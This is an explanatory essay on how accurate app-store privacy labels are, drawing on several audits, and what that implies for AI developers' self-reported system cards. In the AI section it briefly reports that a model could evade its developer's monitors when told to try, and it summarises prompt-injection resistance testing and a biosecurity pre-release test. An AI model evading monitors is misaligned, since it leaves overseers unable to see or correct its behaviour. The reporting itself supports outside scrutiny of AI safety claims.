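# What app store privacy labels teach about self-reported AI safety disclosures

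## How self-reported labels work, in app stores and in AI

A privacy label is a short, standard summary of what an app does with its users' data. The company that makes the app writes the label, which appears on the app's page in an app store. Apple has required labels since December 2020, and Google has required its own version since April 2022 (Krämer, 2024, *The death of privacy policies*). Similarly, when AI developers release a model, they often write and publish their own account of its risks, safety tests and safeguards. Researchers have spent several years comparing privacy labels with what apps actually send over the network, and food and energy labels have a longer history, so there is some evidence on what to expect from the AI documents.

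ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has an app store privacy label, and OpenAI also publishes long safety documents about the models behind it. The app's 2026 page in Apple's App Store lists eight types of data under "Data Linked to You": health and fitness, location, contact info, user content, search history, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics. The sentence above the list begins "The developer, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, indicated". Apple is passing on OpenAI's account of the app without vouching for it. A 2024 version of the page listed only five types, without health and fitness, location or search history. The app may have changed in between, or OpenAI may have come to read Apple's questions differently, but readers can't tell which from the page.

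### Apple's form

OpenAI, like every other developer, produced its label by filling in a form on App Store Connect, the website through which companies submit apps to Apple. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* instructs developers to go through a list of data types and, for each one the app collects, state what it is used for, whether it is linked to the user's identity, and whether anyone uses it for tracking. Many apps contain SDKs (software development kits), which are ready-made code from other companies, such as advertising or analytics firms, and the app's label must include whatever data they collect. Apple will not accept a new app or an update without the answers, but a developer can revise them at any time without submitting a new version of the app.

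Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, describe the finished label as a structure with four layers:

- Four groups of data usage: data that serves to track the user ("Data Used to Track You"), data tied to the user's identity ("Data Linked to You"), data with no such tie ("Data Not Linked to You"), and no collection at all ("Data Not Collected").
- Six purposes: third-party advertising, the developer's own advertising or marketing, analytics, product personalization, app functionality, and other purposes.
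- 14 data types, such as Contact Info or Location.
- 32 data items within those types, such as an email address or a precise location.

Apple has since expanded the list, which now has 16 types and 35 items, by adding scans of the user's surroundings and data on the user's hands and head. An app's page first shows the groups and data types, and users have to tap to see the purposes. If the developer never filled in the form, the app is labeled "No Details Provided".

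Apple defines "tracking" narrowly, as linking data from the app with data from other companies' apps or websites to target or measure advertising, or sharing data with a data broker. An app that follows someone's location is not tracking them under this definition unless it shares the location with a broker or links it with other companies' data for advertising.

The same item can belong to different groups in different apps. Apple's Contacts and News apps both send a device identifier to Apple, but according to their labels, Apple links it to the user's identity in News but not in Contacts. Xiao and colleagues point out that linked and unlinked identifiers are hard to tell apart from the phone because the linking usually happens on the company's servers, so they left that layer of the label out of their checks.

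Whether an item goes on the label at all depends on what Apple means by "collect". An app collects data when it sends the data off the device and the developer or a partner can then read it for longer than it takes to answer the request. A photo editor that does all its work on the phone collects nothing, however private the photos. A weather app that sends the user's coordinates to a server, fetches the forecast and discards the coordinates at once has nothing to declare either. If the developer keeps the coordinates, the label must list precise location, and if the developer rounds them off before storing them, coarse location. (Apple draws the line at three decimal places of latitude and longitude, which is roughly a hundred metres.)

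A label, then, describes a set of data flows, each pairing a piece of user data that leaves the device with the purpose it serves. An outsider who watches an app's network traffic can see the data leave but not how long the server keeps it, so even this basic definition depends partly on facts that only the developer has.

Apple also makes some disclosures optional. Developers may leave a feedback form off the label if people use it only occasionally and by choice, they can see exactly what they are submitting, and nobody uses the data for advertising. For free text, such as messages to a chatbot, developers tick "Other User Content" and need to list a particular kind of data only if the app asks for it. So the health entry on ChatGPT's label may reflect a feature that asks for health data, or OpenAI may have included it out of caution.

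Apple does not check the answers before it publishes them. In the first weeks, the fine print read "this information has not been verified by Apple", according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021). That story covered a Washington Post reporter who had already found a batch of bad labels. Apple's user guide, *About privacy information on the App Store*, describes the information as "self-reported by the developer". Here and below, a self-report is a firm's statement about its own product that nobody else has checked before publication.

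### Google's version, and the idea behind both

Google calls its label the Data Safety section. Its form for developers separates the data an app collects, meaning data that leaves the device, from the data it shares, meaning data that goes to a third party. Apple's label combines the two. Google's form lists 38 data types in 14 categories, and seven purposes. It also covers security practices, which Apple's label does not, such as whether the app encrypts data on its way to the server and whether users can ask for deletion.

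Google's exemptions also differ from Apple's. Google does not count it as sharing when a developer passes data to a "service provider", a company that processes the data on the developer's instructions. It does not count data as collected if the data is end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Developers must declare on the form any data that a server holds in memory just long enough to answer a request, but Google leaves this data off the public label.

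On a March 2025 copy of ChatGPT's Google Play page, reached through Product Hunt, OpenAI declared that the app may share device or other IDs with third parties and may collect location, personal info and three other kinds of data. It also declared that the app encrypts data in transit and that users can request deletion. The 2024 Apple label did not list location. This does not prove an error, because the dates, apps and definitions all differ, but a careful reader comparing the two labels could not tell whether they agree.

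Google, like Apple, is open about the limits of its role. It looks at the form during app review, but tells developers that this review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their answers, because only they have all the information. It may take action if it becomes aware of a discrepancy. Some other store features don't check the label either, though they may appear to. Google explains in its guide for users that an app may advertise an independent security review, which the developer arranges to test the app against a general security standard. The reviewers do not verify the Data Safety section. A "Verified" badge, for now available only to VPN apps (apps that route a user's internet traffic through a private connection), requires the developer to have submitted a declaration, among other things. The closest thing to independent evidence on the page is the list of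 permissions, such as access to the camera, which Google draws from technical information about the app. The list shows what an app can access on the phone, not what it sends elsewhere, so it can differ from the label even when the label is honest.

Krämer traces the idea of the privacy label to work that Kelley, Cranor and colleagues published in 2009, inspired by food packaging. They argued that privacy policies, the long legal texts in which firms describe their data practices, did not inform anyone. Reading the relevant policies would have taken a person more than 200 hours a year, according to a 2008 estimate. A label in the same format for every product would let people take in the main facts quickly and compare products. Apple still uses the phrase "Privacy Nutrition Labels", but the app stores wrote their own definitions and designed their own icons. They enforce the rules through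 their contracts with developers. Either store can refuse an update or remove an app, and Google can also terminate a developer's account.

### What an AI developer discloses

An AI safety disclosure is a developer's published statement about the risks, test results, safeguards or training data of its AI model or product. Two common forms are model cards, which describe a model, and system cards, which also describe the safeguards around it. The difference matters because a company can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a statement about how "the model" behaves could be true of one configuration but not the other.

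OpenAI published its latest flagship card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. The part most like a nutrition label is a set of risk ratings on OpenAI's own scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. Most of a system card looks nothing like a rating, though. The card for the preceding model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, contains four kinds of claim, and an outsider would need different things to check each kind.

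Some claims are about what went into the product. OpenAI says little about its training data except that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information. Someone would need the data or the company's records to test that.

OpenAI also makes claims about how it built the model, and the evidence for them is again inside the company. It reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts. It also reports that it used an automated attacker to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

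OpenAI also reports test scores. It says the model resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, the new model was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Test scores are the claims most like declared data flows, because in principle someone else could rerun the test if they had the same questions, model version and grading method.

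The last kind is a promise about the firm's own conduct. OpenAI says it is monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in its products, and will keep tracking safety results after launch. Such a statement can be true when published and false six months later. Privacy labels also contain promises, though less visible ones. Under Apple's rules, a developer who lists data under "Data Not Linked to You" promises not to link it to the user's identity later.

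OpenAI admits weaknesses in the card, including that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. A change log at the top shows that on September 22 OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. The contents list includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisation Apollo Research, so parts of the card rest on outside work, though readers see that work in OpenAI's own document.

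The bigger contrast with a privacy label is in the form. Apple asks every developer in its store the same questions, while OpenAI chooses the tests in its card, retires those that recent models pass too easily, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. A card can also be much longer than a label. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those models at 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts of it.

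### From disclosure to protection

A label protects people only if it is accurate and someone acts on it. Suppose that a weather app contains an advertising SDK that passes each user's precise location to a data broker. The developer has to know about that flow and declare it. Someone then has to notice the label and understand that "tracking" includes handing data to a broker. That has to lead to a change, such as the person picking a different weather app or the developer removing the SDK to avoid the entry (food-label researchers call this kind of product change reformulation). If the developer left the flow off the label, someone has to find the omission and get it corrected. Otherwise an honest developer's app looks worse than a careless or dishonest competitor's.

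If one visitor in a hundred reads a label, the label can directly change at most one choice in a hundred, however accurate it is. Labels can also lead developers to change their products, which requires fewer readers, since a developer may respond to a single journalist or just to the prospect of having to declare something. Labels do neither reliably if the entries are wrong, and developers have less reason to get them right if nobody looks at them.

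An AI safety disclosure has to pass through the same chain, and there is reason to doubt that ordinary users notice the documents. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, observe that model cards and system cards are written for developers, auditors and other experts. They interviewed 21 American users of AI tools and found that security and privacy information rarely drove the decision to adopt one. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them, ten of whom took it as a sign that the tool was secure. The sample is small and the questions covered privacy and security rather than the wider risks a system card covers, so the study offers only a hint about the second link.

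*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a recent case in which outside scrutiny worked. SecureBio's testers, who study the misuse of biology, received the model three weeks before release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The testers found a weakness in one layer of the product, not a false statement in a card, and they could find it because OpenAI had given them access.

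AI safety disclosures therefore raise three questions: would they be accurate, would they change what people choose or what developers build, and how could anyone outside the company check them?

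## How privacy labels compare with what apps do

Researchers can check a privacy label by running the app, recording what it sends over the network and comparing the recording with what the developer declared. Three large audits of this kind, on apps from 2021 to 2023, found mismatches (any difference between a disclosure and what the product does) in 16%, 67% and 81% of the apps they tested. The rates vary mainly because the researchers chose their apps differently, used them for different lengths of time and disagreed about what belongs on a label. Still, all three audits found a lot of under-reporting, where a developer declares less than the app does.

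### How an audit works

Xiao and colleagues built a system called Lalaine that checks iPhone apps automatically. It installs each app on a jailbroken iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed so that researchers can monitor the app's internal activity. A program then reads the screen, finds the buttons and text boxes, and taps and types through the app for three minutes. It goes at most five screens deep and tries at most 15 actions on each screen. With four phones running at once, Lalaine checks about 600 apps a day.

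While an app runs, its traffic passes through a computer that decrypts and stores it. Lalaine also logs each time the app requests sensitive data from iOS, such as the phone's location, and what iOS returns. Matching the two logs shows which data left the phone. The TED app, for example, requested the phone's advertising identifier, and iOS returned a long string of letters and digits. The same string turned up in the traffic, so the app had sent a device ID. Matching doesn't work for data that comes from the user or the app's own code, so Lalaine looks for that data by searching the traffic for 197 keywords, such as "blood_type", which points to health data.

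A label also has to give the purpose of collecting each item, which network traffic doesn't show directly. Lalaine infers it with a classifier, a statistical model that sorts examples into categories. The classifier uses 13 clues, such as which company owns the receiving server and which part of the app asked for the data. If an advertising SDK requests the location and sends it to an advertising network, the purpose is probably third-party advertising. If the developer's own code sends it to the developer's server, the purpose is probably app functionality, though it could be product personalization, and the researchers found those two hard to tell apart. They checked 1,000 of the classifier's predictions by hand, and 94.3% were right.

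Finally, Lalaine compares what it has observed with the label. To measure Lalaine's error rate, four students explored 81 apps by hand until they thought they had seen every screen. About 89% of the mismatches Lalaine reported in those apps were real, but it found only about 61% of the ones the students found. Many apps require a login with a code sent by email or phone, which an automatic tester can't get past.

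### Three ways a label can be wrong

Xiao and colleagues treat a label as a set of pairs (d, q), where d is a data item and q is a purpose that the developer declared for it. What the app does is another set of such pairs, one for each data flow that the auditors observed. For any item that the app sends, let L be the set of purposes on the label and F the set of purposes observed. (If the developer declared the item under a broader or narrower name, the entry still counts towards L.) There are three possible faults:

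- Neglect disclosure: L is empty. The app sends the item and the developer hasn't declared it at all.
- Contrary disclosure: L is not empty, and L and F each contain a purpose that the other lacks.
- Inadequate disclosure: L is not empty, and F contains every purpose in L plus at least one more.

Suppose an audit of an invented weather app gives these results:

| Data item | Purposes on the label (L) | Purposes observed (F) | Result |
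|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | None | Analytics | Neglect |
| Device ID | App functionality | Third-party advertising | Contrary |
| Precise location | App functionality | App functionality, third-party advertising | Inadequate |
| Email address | App functionality, developer's advertising | App functionality | No fault |
| Crash data | App functionality | Not sent during the test | No fault |

Someone who reads this label wouldn't know that the app sends a user ID. They would know that their location leaves the phone, and might accept that to get a local forecast, but they wouldn't know that an advertiser gets it too. The label lists the device ID but gives a harmless purpose instead of the real one.

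Whether a fault counts as contrary or inadequate disclosure depends on how much the auditors saw. If the weather app also uses the device ID to keep the user logged in, and the auditors missed that, the fault is actually inadequate disclosure. The label is wrong either way, so the number of apps with a fault is more reliable than the split between these two kinds.

The last two rows may be cases of over-reporting, where a developer declares more than the app does, but the model doesn't count them as faults. That is sensible for a short test, because three minutes of traffic can't prove that an app never sends something. An app that doesn't crash, for example, has no crash data to send. To look for over-reporting, researchers can read the app's code instead. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) describes an analysis of the code, screens and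 permissions of 20 Android apps, which found under-reporting in the messaging app Signal and over-reporting in Instagram. Code analysis can also mislead, because an app may contain code that it never runs.

### What the traffic audits found

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) compared the data that 1,687 iPhone apps sent with the apps' privacy labels in the German App Store. They took the top 100 apps of October 2021 in each of 22 categories and removed duplicates. They set up a phone with 18 pieces of data that they could recognise in traffic, such as a made-up Wi-Fi name, and granted the apps permissions in advance. Then they opened each app, left it alone for one minute and searched its traffic for the 18 values. At least 276 apps, about 16%, sent data that the developer had not declared.

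That percentage is too low in one respect, because it includes 641 apps that had no label to contradict. Apple only asked for a label when the developer next updated the app. Among the roughly one thousand apps that did have a label, about 27% sent data they hadn't declared.

Much of the undeclared data was fairly harmless, though. The most common item was the operating system version, which 153 apps sent without declaring. The researchers say this is arguably not personal data. Only 35 of the apps with labels sent the phone's location without declaring it.

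Unless the user agrees to tracking, iOS gives apps a string of zeros in place of the phone's advertising identifier. Koch and colleagues saw 282 apps send these zeros, and 70 of those apps had not declared that they collected identifiers for tracking. The zeros protected the user, but sending them shows that the app was built to send the identifier. Because the zeros are very easy to search for, the researchers concluded that Apple wasn't doing even the simplest checks on labels.

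Xiao and colleagues collected apps between October 2021 and April 2022. They fully tested 5,102 and found at least one of the three faults in 3,423, or 67%. The most common was neglect, with 3,281 apps leaving at least one item off the label completely. Contrary disclosure appeared in 1,628 apps and inadequate disclosure in 677, and some apps had more than one fault. The other 142 apps with faults had only a wrong or missing purpose.

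Here too, the most commonly omitted data was technical, such as the screen size or operating system version. A single detail like that is harmless, but a company can combine a dozen of them to recognise a particular phone. User IDs, device IDs and location were also often missing. The developers of 347 apps had declared "App Functionality" as the purpose of data that the apps used for advertising. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, since people are more willing to share their location for a useful service than for ads. But traffic can't show intent, and a developer could also have assumed that everything an app does is part of its functionality.

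In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues tested 4,986 free Android apps, taking up to 250 of the top apps in each of 20 Google Play categories. They did a trial run in September 2022, then tested the apps still available in March, June and September 2023. Their software used each app for five minutes and logged in with a Google account where possible. When an app asked for consent to data collection, the software ran it once accepting and once declining. Averaged over the three rounds of 2023, 81% of apps had at least one discrepancy with their Data Safety section. 69.2% had a discrepancy in the data they collected, and 43.1% had one in the data they shared.

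Most of these developers had declared something. Apps with a discrepancy had on average about 64% of the entries the researchers thought they needed. But in September 2023, the developers of 504 apps, about one in eight, had declared nothing even though the apps accessed or sent user data.

Developers rarely fixed these problems. Between March and June 2023, only 81 apps went from having discrepancies to having none, while 72 went the other way. In July the researchers also tested 99 of Google's own apps by hand and found discrepancies in 47. Either the form is very hard to complete, even for Google's own teams, or the researchers read the rules differently from Google, which is at least partly true.

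### Why the rates run from 16% to 81%

Apps send less data when nobody is using them, so a test that barely uses an app can miss mismatches with its privacy label. The best measure of this comes from 81 apps that Xiao and colleagues' students explored by hand. The automatic tester, Lalaine, flagged 49 of them (about 60%) after three-minute runs, while the students found mismatches in 64 (79%). Koch and colleagues opened each app for one minute without tapping anything, which must have missed even more, and they call their result a lower bound. They also searched only for values in plain text, while Arkalakis and colleagues searched for encoded and scrambled versions as well.

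The mismatch rate also depends on how many items an audit can detect. Koch and colleagues looked for 18 values and found only five of them in the traffic, while Xiao and colleagues looked for everything on Apple's list. Because a single wrong item makes an app count as mismatched, a longer list raises the rate even if developers are no more careless.

The choice of apps is also a problem, especially for the 67%, which is not an estimate for the whole store. Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps from the American App Store but sampled only from those whose code called certain sensitive iOS functions or whose label disagreed with the privacy policy. That ruled out about 200,000 apps, which probably had fewer mismatches.

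Apps whose label and policy disagreed were also over-represented, making up 2% of the original collection but about a quarter of the sample. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since undeclared data turned up in roughly 64% of the apps whose label and policy agreed and 52% of those where they disagreed. These percentages are approximate because the group sizes in the paper don't quite add up to the total. Leaving out the 200,000 apps probably did more to raise the rate.

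The store's country seems to have little effect on how often privacy labels match what apps do. In April and May 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues used a VPN to download the same 100 apps from the stores of ten countries, including Germany and India. In each country, between 79% and 82% of the apps had a discrepancy between their label and the data they collected.

The definition of a discrepancy probably pushes the Android figure up more than anything else. Google counts data as collected when it leaves the device, but Arkalakis and colleagues didn't check whether it did. They listed 94 functions that apps use to get data from Android, and counted a discrepancy whenever an app called one of them and its label omitted the matching type of data. For example, many apps call a function that returns how hot the phone is, which the researchers filed under "App info and performance". A game might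 use that only to slow down its graphics before the phone overheats. Google's rules wouldn't require the developer to declare this, but the audit would still count a discrepancy.

The 43.1% figure for sharing comes from network traffic, so it is closer to what the two iPhone audits measured. But the researchers appear to define sharing more broadly than Google, which defines it as passing data to a third party. They fault Skype for not declaring that it shared some data it sent over the network, but they don't say that anyone other than the app's own developer received that data.

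Arkalakis and colleagues also deliberately set aside Google's exemptions. Besides the exemptions for service providers and end-to-end encrypted data, Google doesn't require developers to declare sharing if the user has agreed to it in the app after a prominent notice. Arkalakis and colleagues consider these exemptions loopholes and argue that labels should include any data that privacy law covers. That is a reasonable view of what the rules should be, but it means their 81% includes developers who followed Google's rules as well as those who broke them.

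The size of each group is hard to estimate. The consent exemption can't explain most of the discrepancies, because 2,543 of the 3,204 apps with discrepancies in September 2023 never asked for consent. The service-provider exemption might cover many more, but whether it applies depends on what the recipient does with the data, which outsiders can't see.

All these audits are limited because an app can contain tracking code without running it, read data without sending it, or send data to a server that immediately discards it. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Kollnig and colleagues that found at least one tracking library in 80% of the iPhone apps whose developers claimed to collect nothing. That is a reason for suspicion, but a library alone doesn't make a label false. Traffic is better evidence because it shows that data left the phone. But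 Apple doesn't count data as collected if the server discards it at once, so a developer whose app sent the phone's location can still claim that the server discarded it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this defence, though they regard transmission as a strong sign that someone is using the data.

None of the three percentages is the share of labels that break a store's rules. For popular iPhone apps with a label in late 2021, the 27% from Koch and colleagues is probably close to a minimum, because running an app for one minute without touching it reveals little. With normal use the true figure could easily be more than half, but none of these audits tested a random sample of a store's apps against the store's own definitions. The percentages also don't measure how serious the errors are, since an undeclared version number and an undeclared location each count as one mismatch.

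### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Recording an app's traffic takes modified phones and a lot of running time. Comparing the label with the app's privacy policy takes much less work, since both are public and software can read them in bulk. It is also a weaker test, because the developer is responsible for both documents and neither shows what the app does.

Comparing a label with the app's privacy policy can miss errors. If a developer forgets about an SDK when writing both, the two will still match. This seems to be common. In Xiao and colleagues' audit, 2,346 of the apps that sent undeclared data had labels consistent with their policies.

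The test can also make a correct label look wrong. Suppose a company runs an online shop and also offers a torch app, with one privacy policy covering both. The policy has to mention names, addresses, payment details and advertising partners because the shop uses them. The torch app collects nothing, so its label, "Data Not Collected", is accurate, but anyone who compares it with the policy will find many apparent omissions. Lawyers make the problem worse by writing policies to cover whatever the company might do ("we may share your information with partners"), while a label is supposed to describe what one app does now.

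Google and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued about this publicly. In February 2023 Mozilla (2023) compared the privacy labels and privacy policies of the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid apps on Google Play. It found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. It graded 16 apps "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and six "OK". The other three had no completed form. According to their labels, TikTok and Twitter shared no data with third parties, but their policies described sharing it with advertisers and others.

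Google replied that Mozilla had confused company-wide privacy policies with labels for individual apps, The Record reported. Mozilla's researchers answered that they had used the exact policies that developers link to on Google Play, according to Security Boulevard's *'See No Evil'* (2023). Both points are fair. A company-wide policy is poor evidence that one app's label is false, but if it is the only policy on the app's page, a user who wants more detail than the label gives has nothing better to read. TikTok and Twitter are harder to excuse than the torch app because each app is its company's main product. Google's exemptions might still cover some of the data they share, though Mozilla particularly criticised the exemption for service providers.

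Ali and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 474,669 iPhone apps, using labels and policies from January 2024. They trained a language model to sort policy paragraphs by the data they mention, who collects it and why, then translated the results into Apple's categories. About 191,000 apps had labels listing data linked to the user's identity. The model found such data in the policies of 228,000 apps whose labels didn't list it. Of the roughly 173,000 apps with the label "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated they did collect data.

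Broad policies would produce a result like the 97%. Ali and colleagues found that about 65% of the apps they checked may have policies based on templates, and a template will usually mention data collection whether or not the app does any. The policies may also be less reliable than the labels for paid apps. Only 4% of paid apps had a label listing data linked to the user, while the policies suggested 75%. Developers of paid apps may be unusually bad at filling in labels, but an app that charges money has less need for advertising, and some of these developers may have reused a policy from a free app.

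Some of the gap probably comes from how Ali and colleagues translated the policies into Apple's categories. Policies for about 212,000 apps appeared to describe collecting the user's browsing history, but only 658 of those apps (0.3%) listed it on their labels. Apple defines browsing history as content viewed outside the app, such as websites, and Koch and colleagues point out that iOS doesn't let apps read the history of Safari, the iPhone's browser. Ali and colleagues, however, counted any passage about third parties recording a user's "online activities" as browsing history, and such passages are standard in policies written for websites.

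The researchers acknowledge that neither an app's label nor its policy establishes what the app does, and that finding out which is closer to the truth was beyond the scope of their study. They did record the traffic of 30 apps, which differed from both the labels and the policies.

In the most recent of these comparisons, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues collected labels and policies for 6,051 Android apps in August and September 2025. Unlike Alomar and colleagues in their study of children's Android apps, they didn't record any traffic. They used a language model to classify, from each policy, whether the company collects and whether it shares each of Google's 14 categories of data. The model's answers differed from the labels in 33.1% of cases for collection and 31.1% for sharing.

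The result looks much worse when counted by app, but this is almost inevitable with 14 categories. In over 90% of apps, the label omitted at least one category that the privacy policy mentioned. If developers omitted each category a quarter of the time, at random, fewer than 2% of apps would have no omissions. The same arithmetic applies to any claim that most apps have "at least one" discrepancy, including the 81% for Android.

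On the other hand, the agreement in the remaining two-thirds of cases is less reassuring than it sounds. Most apps don't collect most kinds of data, so two documents will often agree on "no" by luck. Khatun and colleagues correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the label and the policy was 0.31 for collection and only 0.16 for sharing. For collection, the observed agreement was 66.9%, which together with the kappa implies that the two would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance alone.

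In most disagreements, the policy mentioned a category and the label didn't. For data sharing, these cases made up 26.0% of all comparisons, and the reverse made up only 5.0%. We would expect this pattern if developers under-report on labels, but also if policies are too broad.

Khatun and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They found 1,315 apps, 21.7% of the total, whose policies had vague statements such as "we may share your information". They had read such a statement as an admission that the company shares every kind of data it collects. To test the effect of this reading, they reduced all their sharing figures by 21.7%, which lowered the disagreement from 31.1% to 24.3%. They conclude that vague policies don't explain the result. The test doesn't show that, because it assumes that vague policies cause only their proportional share of the disagreements. Those policies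 probably cause more, since the researchers read them in the broadest possible way. Removing the 1,315 apps and recalculating the rates would have been a better test.

One of Khatun and colleagues' case studies is ChatGPT's Android app, whose label still listed only device or other IDs as shared. OpenAI's privacy policy mentions many more recipients, including firms that provide hosting, analytics and customer support. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that a security breach at Mixpanel, one of its analytics providers, had exposed the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers. The researchers see this as an example of how much a label can leave out without breaking Google's rules, since OpenAI can treat such firms as service providers.

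The Mixpanel breach also shows why a difference between an app's privacy label and the company's privacy policy isn't necessarily evidence of an error. The breach affected users of OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers build on its models, and OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT users. Mixpanel's data came from the API's website. The policy had to cover that kind of data, but the app's label didn't have to.

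Some labels look wrong even without checking them against a privacy policy. Khatun and colleagues also collected 3,111 Android apps that had no privacy policy, and for 24% of them the developer had declared that the app shares data but collects none. The page for GlobeOne, for instance, listed location, personal information and device IDs as data the app may share, next to the words "No data collected". Koch and colleagues found likely over-reporting in Apple's labels from November 2021. The developers of 239 apps had declared that they use crash data to track people, and the researchers suspect that most of them ticked the wrong box.

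## Why developers get their labels wrong

Traffic audits show that many privacy labels are wrong, but not why. The remedy depends on the reason. A clearer form would help a developer who misread a question, but one who earns money from an omission probably won't correct it until somebody checks. Researchers have found evidence for five explanations: developers misunderstand the form, don't know what other companies' code in their apps does, don't update their answers, rely on exemptions in the stores' rules, or profit from leaving something out.

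### Misunderstanding the form

In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) studied these mistakes by watching 12 iPhone developers fill in a copy of Apple's form for apps they had worked on. The developers could consult anything they normally would, except the app's existing label. The researchers then went through Apple's definitions with each developer and asked what the app actually did with its data.

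Nine of the 12 participants had made errors, and seven of those confirmed and fixed them during the interview. They generally needed prompting. The researchers told the first two participants only that they were welcome to correct mistakes. Those two made little effort to do so, so the researchers began pointing out likely errors to the other ten. Eight of the apps already had a published label, and in six cases the new label disagreed with it.

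Two misunderstandings were especially common, with eight developers showing each, and they lead to opposite errors. One was the belief that data is "linked" to a user only if it identifies someone by itself, which leads developers to under-report. The researchers showed seven developers a table with a user ID, a phone number and the date of the last login in each row, and asked which were linked to the user. All three are, because the date is stored next to the phone number, but only two developers got this right.

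The other misunderstanding was about "tracking", which Apple defines narrowly. Developers took the word to mean almost any monitoring, so they declared too much. One thought it meant following someone's location in the background, even though Apple's definition was on the screen as he filled in the form. Another wasn't sure whether crash reports counted as tracking and declared them just in case.

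The study included only twelve developers and mostly small apps, so it cannot establish how common such mistakes are. But the developers had nothing to gain from making a false label in front of researchers, so their errors show that people can get the form wrong without meaning to. The real error rate may well be higher, since some participants said they took more care than they would at work.

Google's form causes similar trouble. For *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues emailed Android developers about odd patterns in their labels, received 889 usable replies and analysed 225 in detail. One developer said that a colleague whose first language wasn't English hadn't understood the word "ephemerally". The developer said the colleague had ticked a box stating that the app did not process data ephemerally, and the data did not appear on the public label. Under Google's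 rules, that answer should have kept the data on the label, so either the colleague ticked something else or the developer was still confused. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* also puts part of the blame on Google's abstract definition of collected data.

### Other companies' code

Developers who understand every question can still get a label wrong if they don't know what data their app's SDKs collect. Six of the developers in the study by Li and colleagues missed data that SDKs collected. They tended to think only of the data they could see, such as the crash reports an analytics service showed them.

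Many SDK makers publish instructions on how to declare their data, but none of the developers who used such SDKs consulted the instructions during the study. One had persuaded his team to replace Google Analytics, partly because he couldn't work out what to declare for it. When the interviewer showed him Google's page of instructions, he was surprised it existed.

Reading SDK makers' label instructions might not have helped developers much, however. Xiao and colleagues looked for these instructions for the 30 most popular SDKs in the iPhone apps they studied and found them for 18. They compared the instructions with the SDKs' network traffic and judged 14 inadequate: nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague.

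Flurry, an analytics SDK, was one of those with incomplete instructions. The researchers saw it collect precise location from 76 apps. Its instructions told developers to declare device IDs, product interaction and other usage data, but didn't mention location. Developers of those apps who followed the instructions exactly would therefore have published false labels.

AppsFlyer, another SDK maker, told developers that it collected only coarse location, but the researchers saw precise coordinates arrive at its server. They suggest that AppsFlyer may have misunderstood Apple's distinction between coarse and precise location. Facebook wrote in its instructions that it "may" receive various kinds of data, so developers couldn't tell from them which boxes to tick. Of the 908 apps with Facebook's SDK, 694 had labels that didn't disclose the data the SDK collected.

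Some business owners never deal with the form. They buy an app from a company that generates apps automatically, and that company may fill in the label too. Xiao and colleagues found 15 apps made by one such company, Appy Pie, that were wrongly labeled "Data Not Collected", although Appy Pie builds advertising and analytics code into its apps.

All this makes other companies' code the best-documented cause of under-reporting. In the same audit, about 97% of the undeclared data from games went to third parties. But developers may still have known about data that went to third parties. OneSignal, a notification service, received undeclared data from 250 apps. It offers developers a function for sending it information about users, and a trade union's app sent it social security numbers and employee IDs. Whoever wrote that app's code must have known about this data, though they may not have realised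 that it belonged on the label.

Developers could check what their apps send by recording the traffic, as auditors do, but many seem not to. Alomar, Reardon and colleagues surveyed 53 developers of children's Android apps for *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, and 60% did not use traffic analysis before submitting their labels. In 55% of cases, a non-technical team filled in the form.

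### Neglect

A label that was right when the developer wrote it becomes wrong if the app changes and the label doesn't. In *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues tracked the labels of 926,240 iPhone apps from July 2021 to October 2024. Developers changed the labels of only 51,364 apps (5.5%), and most of those changed just once.

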